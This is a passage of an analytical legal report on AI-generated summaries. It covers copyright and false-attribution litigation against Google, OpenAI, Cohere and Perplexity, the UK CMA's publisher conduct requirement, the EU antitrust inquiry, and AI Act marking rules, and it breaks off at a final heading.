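Any provider can call its summariser an accessibility feature, and some will do so once the name helps them get round publishers' refusals. An auditor could ask four questions:

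1. What is this recipient unable to do with the original, and does the conversion fix it?
2. Does the tool pass on everything unless the recipient asks for less?
3. Have people with the disability tested it, and did they understand more or only feel more confident?
4. Does the provider use the text for anything except this recipient's request?

Captions on a relay call do well on all four criteria if the provider has tested them with deaf users. A phone alert that condenses the clinic's notice for everyone fails the first two. The simplifier meets the second only if it keeps every claim. Google's examples show that this is difficult, so the original should stay beside the simplified text.

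The questions apply to each use of a tool, because the same software can serve both access and convenience. For someone with severe fatigue who can manage only two sentences at a time, a short summary is the accessible version, and by asking for it she has waived completeness, as the relay user does. Someone who uses the same software to get through the news faster has a good reason, but it doesn't entitle them to override a newspaper's refusal.

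Companies can also move from captioning into summarising as they grow. Nagish, one of the two firms certified for automated relay, is now called Rylo and is expanding from captioned calls into a broader AI communication platform, according to Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *From Captions to Context* (2026). Its chief executive, Tomer Aharoni, argues that accessible communication must do much more than turn speech into text. He may well be right, since a deaf person who joins a meeting late needs context as much as captions. But if a company like this added automatic summaries of calls, its caption certification would not cover them, and they would have to pass the four questions separately.

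Publishers will worry that people would falsely claim to be disabled. Asking for medical proof would be intrusive and would exclude people without a diagnosis. A provider could instead let anyone turn on an accessibility setting that overrides publishers' refusals, and commit not to store the converted text, train on it or show it to anyone else. Some people would turn the setting on without needing it, but publishers would lose little because those people would already have the page open.

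## Publishers' court cases over paraphrase and false attribution

Suppose a local newspaper reports that Hillside Clinic is moving its blood tests because the roof at Park Road leaks, and an AI search engine uses the article to answer a patient's question. The newspaper might object that the answer copies its reporter's prose, or that the patient no longer has any reason to visit its site, so it loses the advertising income that paid the reporter. The answer might also falsely say the newspaper reported that the clinic is closing.

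Publishers who sue often bring all these complaints at once, but courts test each one separately. The more closely an answer follows the article, the stronger the copying claim and the weaker the false attribution claim. An answer that gets the whole story wrong in new words probably copies nothing from the article.

### When a paraphrase copies

Copyright protects how a writer expresses facts but not the facts themselves, so anyone may report that the blood tests are moving to Mill Street. Expression can include the reporter's choice and order of details as well as her exact wording. In the United States, a publisher has to show that the defendant copied its article and that the result is substantially similar to the protected parts. The defendant can then argue fair use, which depends partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original.

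The closest precedent for a news summariser concerns summaries written by people. Comline sold English abstracts of articles from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline Business Data* (1999), a final judgment, a US appeals court found that nearly all the abstracts at issue infringed copyright because they followed the articles' structure so closely, even though translation had made every word new. The court also rejected Comline's fair use defence.

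Rulings on AI summaries have so far made a similar distinction, though all are interim rulings on whether a claim may go forward. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over ChatGPT's bullet-point abridgements because they differed too much from its articles in style, length and sentence structure. That October he let novelists pursue a claim over a detailed ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones*. The outcomes differ partly because a novelist invents the plot, so a summary of it takes her expression, whereas a summary of a news story can consist entirely of facts.

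The main ruling on news came two weeks later, in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Fourteen publishers, including the Guardian, Forbes and the Los Angeles Times, had sued the Canadian AI company Cohere over what they called "substitutive summaries", which are detailed enough to replace the article. Cohere replied that its model, Command, "incorporates the abstracted facts into new and original sentences" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025). Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim, holding that the publishers had adequately alleged outputs "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles (Tobitt, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*, 2025).

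The judge hasn't decided whether any summary infringed copyright or whether fair use would excuse it. She also didn't have to consider the claims about Cohere's training or its live crawling of news sites, because Cohere hadn't challenged them at this stage, according to News/Media Alliance's *Judge denies Cohere motion to dismiss*.

In a December ruling, *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) dismissed some of the claims that Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag, had brought against OpenAI and let others continue. He rejected the argument that ignoring robots.txt amounts to breaking through an access control, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A US publisher that relies on a preference signal like robots.txt therefore can't expect the law on access controls to enforce it, though it can still sue over what the AI produces.

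Providers can take some guidance from these cases even before a final judgment. A line giving the clinic's new address is safe. A 300-word retelling that covers the reporter's points in the same order is risky, even if no sentence matches. An auditor who checks only for repeated phrases will miss such a retelling, so she should also compare the choice and order of details.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

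The leading European case, *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), concerns a Hungarian news site and a singer called Kozsó. In July 2023 the site reported that he wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Later, an unknown user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article in Hungarian. As Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, and reported that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article contained none of this. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres, so the invention wasn't even consistent.)

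Like Company, which owns the site, relies on a right that Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives press publishers for two years after publication. This right is separate from copyright, which the company doesn't claim in the article. Internet companies need the publisher's permission to reproduce its articles online or make them available to the public. The right doesn't cover links, very short extracts, or private use by individual readers.

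In 2025 the Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on Copyright Rules Applying to AI Chatbot* (2025) sets out:

- Does an answer that closely resembles a press article communicate it to the public, and does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word?
- Does training a model on articles reproduce them?
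- If so, does the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, allow it?
- If a user's prompt quotes or refers to an article and the answer displays its content, has the provider reproduced it?

The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, urged the judges to be cautious. Its May 2026 *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, without solving the problems of creators' consent and pay. That is a fair worry about the training questions, but it has less force against a narrow ruling on answers.

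The court's Grand Chamber, which sits for important cases, heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller (2026). Judge Octavia Spineanu-Matei asked Google whether it accepted that a model might reproduce text it had memorised. Google's counsel said that nobody could rule this out for a statistical system, but that there was no evidence of it here, as Hong reported for Courthouse News. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, objected to a line of questioning from Advocate General Maciej Szpunar because he thought it threatened the usual separation between a model's inputs and outputs.

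In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) advises the judges to leave the training questions unanswered, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In case they answer anyway, he adds that the data-mining exception generally permits training. The judges are still deliberating and may disagree with him.

Advocate General Szpunar proposes that an answer about the news can infringe the publisher's right in either of two ways, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The article may have been obtained unlawfully, such as by circumventing a paywall, or the answer may reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A bare answer such as "8 Mill Street" doesn't meet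 the second condition, even if it satisfies the reader, because it takes only a fact. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible where such copying is inherent in its business model, or where it hasn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented Szpunar's opinion as bad news for Google, which was partly right. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to their use in chatbots. He also did not accept that rewording an article is enough to avoid the publisher's right. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a paper funded by Google, had argued for more room to use publishers' text, at least for paraphrases that stay within "very short extracts".

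Szpunar doubted that the dolphin summary infringed. Gemini made up the pool and the critics, so it could hardly have copied the site's way of describing them. The errors a reader would most resent therefore weaken Like Company's infringement claim. The company had a better complaint about false attribution, since the user had asked what its site reported and got an invented account.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the economics of Szpunar's opinion. He counted 34 statements about the market, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers who can block chatbots, and sue over recognisable answers, are in a "strong bargaining position". Yet Szpunar also observes that blocking Google's bots may affect how a site appears in search. Schrepel adds that a chatbot refused by one publisher can use another publisher's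 content.

His second point seems stronger than his first, at least for the Gemini app, which publishers can already opt out of through Google-Extended without leaving search. A publisher with exclusive reporting might have bargaining power for a day or so, until its competitors have rewritten the story.

### When a summary takes the readers

A publisher has no legal claim merely because a summary draws away its readers. The US Supreme Court came close to creating one in 1918, when it stopped a wire service from rewriting the Associated Press's fresh war news and selling it as its own. Later courts left little of that "hot news" doctrine. In April 2025 Stein dismissed newspapers' claims of this kind against OpenAI and Microsoft because copyright law displaces them. That left antitrust law, which prohibits a company with market power from using it to shut out competition.

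Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued Google in September 2025. Its central theory was reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful firm makes its customers give it something in return for its services. Penske argued that because publishers need Google's search traffic, Google could make them supply articles for AI Overviews as a condition of appearing in search. Penske Media's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026) also defended a tying claim, which alleges that Google makes customers who want search take its AI answers too. PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* (2026) describes the underlying grievance, that publishers had let Google crawl their pages in exchange for visitors and Google had changed the terms.

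Penske alleged that AI Overviews appeared on about a fifth of the Google searches that linked to its sites, and that its commission from products readers bought through its links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Google spokesman José Castañeda told Columbia Journalism Review that Google sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day and that people use Search more with AI Overviews. Both sides could be right, since Google could send that many clicks overall while magazines suffered steep losses.

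Independent figures support Penske's claim that AI summaries reduce clicks. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. Searches that trigger summaries differ from others, so this comparison can't show whether the summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen's study, which found a 40% drop in clicks, is better evidence.

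In its motion to dismiss, Google called Penske's suit an attack on lawful product improvements, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026). Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the suit on 30 September 2026, along with a similar one by the education company Chegg. He wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", according to *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which cites Reuters.

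Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*, reports that Mehta found no agreement by Google to trade traffic for content. Publishers put pages online, Google crawls them, and some visitors arrive, but neither side has promised anything. 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, lists further reasons for the dismissal: Chegg and Penske Media hadn't shown the separate products that tying requires, and they had defined the market for their attempted-monopoly claim too vaguely. Mehta didn't rule on the state-law claims.

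Judge Mehta acknowledged the harm to publishers when he dismissed their antitrust claims against Google, according to *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026). The ruling is more discouraging for publishers because better traffic data wouldn't have changed it. *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (Law360, 2026) reports that Mehta had already dismissed a suit by two small newspaper groups in March, finding that they lacked standing and hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news. Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Both dismissals ended the cases in his court without a trial, and no appeals court has yet overturned either. Public authorities have wider powers than private plaintiffs, and several are using them.

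### Words the newspaper never wrote

The classic American case on false attribution is *Gilliam v. ABC* (1976), which involved Monty Python. In 1975 the network ABC broadcast a 90-minute special of the comedians' programmes after cutting 24 minutes, partly to fit in adverts. An appeals court ordered a preliminary injunction, which barred ABC from showing the special again while the case continued. The judges thought ABC had probably infringed copyright and had probably also broken the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, by presenting a mutilated version as the group's work.

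One judge, Murray Gurfein, thought a notice saying that ABC had done the editing would have dealt with the Lanham Act claim. His colleagues doubted that a few words on screen could correct the false impression, especially as viewers couldn't compare the cut version with the original. A phone owner can compare a summary with the original message by tapping the alert, which gives a provider a better argument than ABC had, though how much better depends on how many people tap.

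The Lanham Act forbids using a name or mark in a way likely to confuse people about who made, sponsored or approved something. In 2003 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, holding that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced them, not whoever had the ideas in them. So a journalist can't easily use the Act to complain that an AI used her reporting without credit. A newspaper whose name appears on text it didn't write still has a reasonable claim, because the name itself misleads the reader.

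The publishers suing Cohere also objected to invented articles that carried their names. The Guardian had published an article about survivors returning to the site of the Nova music festival massacre in Israel. According to the publishers' complaint, Cohere's Command model produced a supposed Guardian article that confused the massacre with a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports that Judge McMahon allowed claims of trademark infringement and false designation of origin to proceed, based on the display of publishers' marks with invented articles. For this interim ruling, it was enough that a reader could plausibly have taken the article for the Guardian's. The publishers will have to prove confusion later.

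Newspapers have also sued under trademark dilution law, which protects famous names from damage even when nobody is confused. The Denver Post and its sister papers alleged that ChatGPT had credited the Post with research suggesting that smoking could cure asthma. Stein let their dilution claims proceed in April 2025, in another interim ruling. Only famous names qualify, which would rule out most local papers and certainly the clinic.

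In *Dow Jones v. Perplexity*, the publishers of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued for both copying and false attribution. They allege that Perplexity answered a question about a Post article by repeating two of its paragraphs and adding five that the Post had never published. In August 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but her ruling was about whether her court could hear the case, so it gives no useful guidance on whether invented paragraphs break the Lanham Act.

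In British law, section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a person the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author. A case under an older version of the rule, *Moore v. News of the World* (1972), fits AI summaries rather well. The newspaper had published an article under the singer Dorothy Squires's name, presented as her own words, though she hadn't written it. The Court of Appeal upheld her award for false attribution, which was only £100, compared with £4,300 for libel.

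*Clark v. Associated Newspapers* (1998), a final judgment after trial, concerned a newspaper's spoof diaries of the politician Alan Clark. The paper named the real writer near the top, but in less prominent type than Clark's name and picture. The judge held that a correction has to be as bold and precise as the false impression it corrects, and that this one wasn't. A provider that relies on a small icon or italics to disclose rewriting might fail that test. Clark also won on passing off, the English claim against misrepresentations that damage commercial goodwill. A company such as the BBC could bring the same claim.

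The moral right of integrity, in section 80 of the same Act, lets authors object to additions, deletions or alterations that distort their work or harm their reputation. It is of limited use to newsrooms because it doesn't apply to works made to report current events and largely excludes work that employees create for an employer. A freelance essayist might be able to use it, but the reporter covering the clinic couldn't. Translation doesn't count as an alteration for this purpose, so at least one accessibility tool is unaffected.

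### False statements about somebody else

The people an AI summary harms most may be third parties it describes. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. He had sued several solar lenders, but not Wolf River. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts and has put its losses at more than $100 million. No ruling on the merits is known.

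The case tests a protection Google has long relied on, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for information that someone else provided. A newspaper excerpt clearly qualifies as such information. An AI Overview draws on other people's pages, but Google's model writes the sentences, so an accusation that appears on none of those pages is hard to describe as someone else's information. A provider that moves from excerpts to summaries should probably assume that Section 230 no longer protects it.

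False statements do not always lead to damages. *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, is the clearest judgment for a provider. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon found that the claim was untrue, and Walters could not show fault or loss. Wolf River's alleged facts are much stronger because its customers apparently believed what they read and acted on it.

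German courts have ruled on two such disputes in interim proceedings. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg barred xAI from repeating a false statement by its chatbot Grok about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court treated the statement as xAI's own, despite the usual warning that AI makes mistakes. In the same month the regional court in Frankfurt refused a doctors' association an injunction against a Google AI Overview about an operation. The judges found that the overview wasn't wrong when read as a whole, but accepted that false information in an overview could unlawfully obstruct the businesses it displaces.

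The Frankfurt approach of reading the text as a whole suits a search page, where the reader can see several sentences and the links under them, but a locked phone may show only six words.

### Summaries written on the reader's phone

Most of these cases involve companies that fetch articles to their own servers and send back the answers. When the phone itself condenses an alert, the provider never receives the text, and nobody but the phone's owner sees the result. That changes the prospects of each claim:

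| Claim | What the claimant has to show | The difficulty on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The provider copied protected expression, or is responsible for someone who did | The publisher sent the alert to the phone, the owner's device makes any copy, and a short summary is mostly facts |
| EU press publishers' right | An internet company used the article online | The owner's private use is exempt |
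| US antitrust | Market power, plus an agreement, a tie or exclusion of rivals | The publisher still reaches the reader through its own app |
| Section 84 (UK) | Someone put a work before the public under the wrong name | Each summary goes to one person, and a single line may be too short to be a literary work |
| Lanham Act or passing off | Misleading use of a name, with likely confusion; passing off also needs damage | Proving what the phone displayed |
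| Defamation | A false, damaging statement reached at least one other person, usually through the publisher's fault | No settled answer on who publishes words composed on the reader's own phone |

A publisher's best claim is therefore over the use of its name. The provider can say that it never copied the alert, but it can't easily deny choosing to put its model's words beside the publisher's logo, because the same design appears on every phone. The BBC made essentially this complaint to Apple but never took it to court. Apple could argue that the logo only shows which app sent the alert, and that owners who switched summaries on know that Apple's model wrote them. That argument is weaker if summaries were on by default, or if the summary label is much smaller than the logo.

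A newspaper can gather proof fairly easily by sending its own alerts to test phones and recording the results, because many phones will make the same mistake. This works less well for bundles, which vary from phone to phone. For those, the newspaper would have to rely on readers' screenshots, as EQL did with Yahoo.

Defamation is the natural claim for people named in a summary. A provider would be unwise to rely on the defence that it wrote only the software. The owner gave no instruction about that message, so the provider is the only remaining candidate for the summary's author. A court might still find no fault in a company that tested its model carefully and withdrew it quickly, so providers have good reason to keep their test records.

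Senders who are neither publishers nor public figures have few grounds to sue. The friend who texted about learning to sail owns the copyright in his message, if it is long enough to qualify, but the summary "offers condolences" copies none of it. He has no trademark, no commercial goodwill and no measurable loss. The clinic's position is only slightly better. Patients trust its name, but proving that they were confused would cost it more than it lost on the phone calls.

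## What regulators require

Most senders have too little money or too little at stake to sue. A regulator can act for them by setting rules in advance, without anyone having to prove a loss first. The most detailed rules so far come from the UK and cover Google's use of publishers' pages in its search engine.

### The UK order

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, gained new powers over the largest technology firms in 2025. It can designate a firm with substantial and entrenched market power in an activity as having "strategic market status" there, and then impose rules called conduct requirements, even if the firm has broken no law. The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025. On 3 June 2026 it imposed its first conduct requirement, which it called a world first.

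The binding text, in the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, is short. Google must:

- let publishers withhold their content from the training and grounding of its generative AI, both in search and in other products such as the Gemini app, with control over grounding in search down to single pages;
- not get round a refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere;
- explain how it uses the content and what the controls do;
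- give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features;
- take reasonable steps to attribute that content "clearly, accurately", with a clear way to reach it;
- explain how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI answers;
- not penalise publishers who refuse, for example by ranking them lower.

A publisher is anyone who makes content available on the web, so the clinic has the same rights as a national newspaper.

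The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* describe the limits of Google's duties. Training includes fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model with further examples), but Google doesn't have to remove pages that its models have already learned from. Google may not knowingly pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages if whoever compiled them obtained the pages legally. Publishers objected that the legality of many such datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that anyone can use those datasets. That is true, but the exception still lets Google train on the pages of publishers that have opted out.

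The attribution duty comes closest to requiring fidelity, but it may not require an accurate paraphrase. If an AI Overview names Hillside Clinic, links to its notice and reports that the clinic "recommends" the warfarin test, the clinic could argue that this attributes its words inaccurately. Google could answer that it named and linked the right source, and that the duty is about crediting content, not paraphrasing it well. The CMA wants users to be able to check an answer against its source, which slightly favours Google's reading. Google also need only take "reasonable steps", and it may weigh attribution against design and user experience.

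### What the CMA refused

Publishers asked for much more. The CMA explains why it refused in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the decision that accompanies the order.

Some wanted a complaints process, so that a newspaper could demand a correction when an AI answer misattributed its work. Google argued that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers already expose systematic problems. The CMA accepted that publishers can't see this feedback, but thought a dedicated process would be too onerous because a material fraction of several billion websites might complain. A publisher that is still unhappy can withdraw the affected page.

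That fallback is weak for a sender who cares about accuracy, because the next answer may rely on a worse source. A narrower process could have dealt with the volume problem. Google already verifies site owners through Search Console, so it could have taken complaints only from them, and only about health, safety, money or named people. The CMA's one-page summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (August 2026), lists explaining how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution among Google's duties, but nothing obliges Google to reply to them.

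The CMA's draft would also have required Google to provide figures on how factual its answers are. Google objected that the figures would reveal sensitive information to rivals, help people game its systems and be of no use to publishers. The CMA dropped the requirement because nobody could compare Google's figures with anyone else's if only Google had to publish them, and because it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services.

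The EBU's tests give that last point mixed support, because Gemini's answers were about as accurate as the other assistants' but much worse sourced. They covered the Gemini app and not AI Overviews, so they don't refute the CMA, but they do suggest that somebody should measure attribution as well as factuality. The CMA could have obtained these measurements without publishing them, because Google must already send it a confidential compliance report with detailed metrics, which could have included error rates.

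Many publishers wanted separate controls for each feature so that they could, for example, stay in AI Overviews but leave AI Mode. Google replied that Search is an integrated product and that people increasingly move between the two features as if they were one. The CMA thought separate controls might work but would be more burdensome and could make the choice too complicated for publishers. It rejected them, along with separate statistics for each feature.

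The complexity argument isn't very convincing, since the order already requires page-level control, which takes far more upkeep than a second switch. Google argues more convincingly that if AI Overviews and AI Mode merge, a switch for only one of them will soon be pointless. But that isn't a reason for Discover, a feed people read without searching for anything, to share a switch with them. Abu-Fadel reports that David Buttle, who founded a publishers' coalition on AI standards, thinks this bundling will deter publishers from opting out.

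Others argued for an opt-in rule, because AI answers go beyond the permission publishers gave when they let Google crawl their pages for search. The CMA answered that its powers address Google's position in search and that creators' control over AI use is a matter for the government's separate work on copyright, so it did not decide whether opt-out is better than opt-in. One respondent had warned that the CMA might create a two-tier system, in which Google needed consent while every other AI developer only had to follow copyright law. Google also complained that it would face heavier restrictions than its close rivals.

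The most expensive request was for a separate AI crawler. Googlebot currently collects pages for both search and AI. With two crawlers, a publisher could block the AI one in robots.txt and check its server logs to see whether Google had obeyed. The CMA judged this about as effective as better controls but costlier. Google's search crawler made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, according to figures the CMA cites, and running a second one at that scale would burden Google and every site it visited. The CMA also noted that Google would still need monitoring because it could pass pages between its systems internally. That is right, but a separate crawler would have given publishers at least one check that didn't depend on trusting Google or the regulator.

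### Deadlines and compliance

Most of the CMA's order took effect on 3 December 2026, and page-level control is due by 3 March 2027. Several publishers had said six months was too long, because Google could build on existing systems. Google said page-level control would take nine months and require constant re-crawling of pages, which would burden both Google and publishers. The CMA allowed the nine months but saw no evidence that the extra crawling would be needed. The order runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

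Google has met the deadlines so far, at least for the main controls. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* noted that the click data was still missing in June, but the data arrived two days before the deadline. Google's single switch for all AI search features is a nuisance to publishers but not a breach, since the CMA chose not to require more.

The CMA expects publishers to be able to identify visits from AI features easily, so that they can judge the quality of those visits themselves. A shop, for example, could see whether people who arrive from an AI Overview buy anything. Search Console totals can't show that, so the links would need a label that the shop's own software can read. An auditor should test separately whether they have one.

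Google must report on its compliance every six months in the first year, then annually if the CMA is satisfied, and the CMA expects a public summary. Google thought six-monthly reports too frequent and a third-party audit disproportionate. The CMA kept the reports but dropped the idea of an initial independent audit. Its *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* still requires Google to disclose whether anyone has audited its compliance, with the methods and results. The CMA can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. Anyone who suffers a loss because of a breach can also sue, so a wrongly downranked publisher wouldn't have to wait for the regulator.

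Google may also pay publishers not to opt out. The CMA expressly states that Google doesn't breach the ban on penalties by promoting its AI features or by negotiating an agreement about a publisher's use of the controls. According to Tobitt, publishers that sign Google's new deals can't opt out. Paid agreements are partly what the CMA hoped for, because it wants publishers to have more bargaining power. But the clinic and most local newspapers won't get an offer. The CMA will monitor the deals publishers get and has promised to bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed.

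### How far the order reaches

The order binds only Google, not Apple, OpenAI or Perplexity, and covers only pages that Google's search crawlers collect. It doesn't help if Gmail summarises the clinic's email badly or an Android phone garbles the clinic's alert, because the clinic sent those messages directly to its patients.

It also covers only what Google shows to people in the UK, but the publisher can be anywhere. A French newspaper can therefore withhold an article from AI answers shown in London. The CMA chose this scope so that publishers that withdrew wouldn't lose readers to foreign rivals that couldn't. It added the ban on retaliation, which isn't limited to UK users, in case Google punished a site in other countries for refusing in the UK.

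Another CMA proposal could extend the attribution duty to other companies. Rijo (2026), in *CMA would put AI assistants on a 12-slot Google choice screen*, describes a September plan under which Google would have to let UK users of Android and Chrome choose their search service from a list of up to twelve. AI assistants could appear on the list for the first time, and one condition for being listed concerns the attribution of publishers' content. The CMA published the consultation responses on 26 October (*Google's general search services*, 2026), and Rijo expected a decision by the end of the year. The condition would have limited force, since an assistant that ignored it would lose only its place on the list, though that could be expensive for a small company trying to compete with Google.

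### The European Union's case against Google

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation, case AT.40983, into Google's use of online content for AI. It is examining whether Google abuses a dominant position by using publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting publishers refuse unless they give up their place in search. The investigation also covers YouTube, where the Commission suspects that Google trains its models on videos without letting creators refuse, while barring rival AI developers from training on them.

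The opt-out that the CMA forced on Google bears on the first strand because publishers everywhere can now opt out and keep their ordinary search listing. The Commission has therefore asked publishers whether the opt-out is effective. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that answers to the questionnaire were due on 28 August and may determine whether the opt-out is enough. Reuters also covered the inquiry in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

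Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July, and in October five French publishers' associations submitted evidence from the launch, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission was then still investigating, and it has no deadline for such cases. It can fine a company up to 10% of its global annual revenue, or end the case by accepting binding promises from the company.

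French publishers are also seeking payment at home, which an opt-out doesn't settle. Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reports that daily newspapers complained to the French competition authority in August. Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, adds that they want the authority to force Google to pay for AI Overviews, and that the request echoes a ruling against Meta in July. In 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for failing to negotiate in good faith with publishers over the press publishers' right.

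The UK's CMA had to show that Google had entrenched power and that the rule was proportionate, whereas the European Commission has to prove an abuse. The CMA took about eight months from designation to order. The Commission's case will take longer, but a finding of abuse would give publishers a stronger basis for claiming damages.

### Marking AI text under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to every provider that offers its system in the EU. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The marking must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

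These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. A companion to the data-protection proposals in the Digital Omnibus gave older systems more time. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 that providers of systems already on the market would have until 2 December to add the marking. On that timetable, the extra time for summary features launched before August has ended.

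The Commission also organised the drafting of a code of practice. Under the drafts, providers would combine several kinds of mark, because no single kind is reliable alone. Signing is voluntary, but it gives signatories a ready way to show that they comply. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 also help with interpreting the article, though only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

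Short texts are hard to mark as AI-generated. Watermarking, a method for longer texts, slightly shifts the model's choice of words in a pattern that a detector can recognise. The detector needs many words to distinguish the pattern from chance, and an alert such as "Clinic moves to Mill Street 14 Dec; eat nothing after midnight" has only eleven. The phone's software would have to attach a label as metadata instead, and a screenshot would not preserve it.

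### Whether a phone alert escapes the rule

Article 50(2) has an exemption that seems to fit summarisers. The marking duty doesn't apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't "substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof" (its meaning).

A provider would have trouble calling a phone alert standard editing. Correcting the spelling in the clinic's notice is standard editing, but replacing its seventy words with eleven new ones is closer to writing a new notice. The provider has a better argument under the second limb, that a good summary changes the words but not the meaning. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how the "or" between the data and its meaning is read. Read naturally, the exemption covers only systems that substantially alter neither, and a summary always alters the data.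 On a looser reading, preserving the meaning would be enough, which would also exempt a faithful translation.

The looser reading doesn't exempt the phone alert about the clinic from marking, because "Clinic moves" changes what the notice meant. It might exempt the inbox preview, which was accurate but left out the warfarin instruction, if leaving out an instruction isn't a substantial change. But a provider can't mark only the summaries that altered the meaning, because its software would have to know which those were, and if it knew, it should show the original instead. Apple would also find it hard to claim that its summaries don't change the meaning of headlines, because its own settings screen warns owners that they may.

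The term "deployer" also causes a problem. Under the Act, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A patient reading alerts on her own phone is therefore not a deployer, and the clinic wrote the message but doesn't use the system. So nobody in the case clearly fits as a deployer who provides the input, unless Apple does. The exemption was probably written for an office worker who asks a tool to tidy up her own draft. She knows what she wrote and can reject the result, and neither is true of someone reading a notification summary. The safest course for a provider is to mark every summary.

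A machine-readable mark wouldn't do much for the patient, because someone glancing at a locked screen can't read it. Article 50(4) requires visible disclosure when a deployer publishes AI-generated or manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. An AI headline in Discover about a drone ban seems to fall within this if Google shows it in the EU. It is much harder to argue that a summary on one person's phone has been published.

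The disclosure duty has an exception for text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. That would give the clinic a reason to have its receptionist correct a summary before putting it on the website. But neither duty requires the text to be accurate, and neither is owed to the sender. A false headline under a newspaper's name could comply if it carried the required marks.

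### The rule for broadcasts

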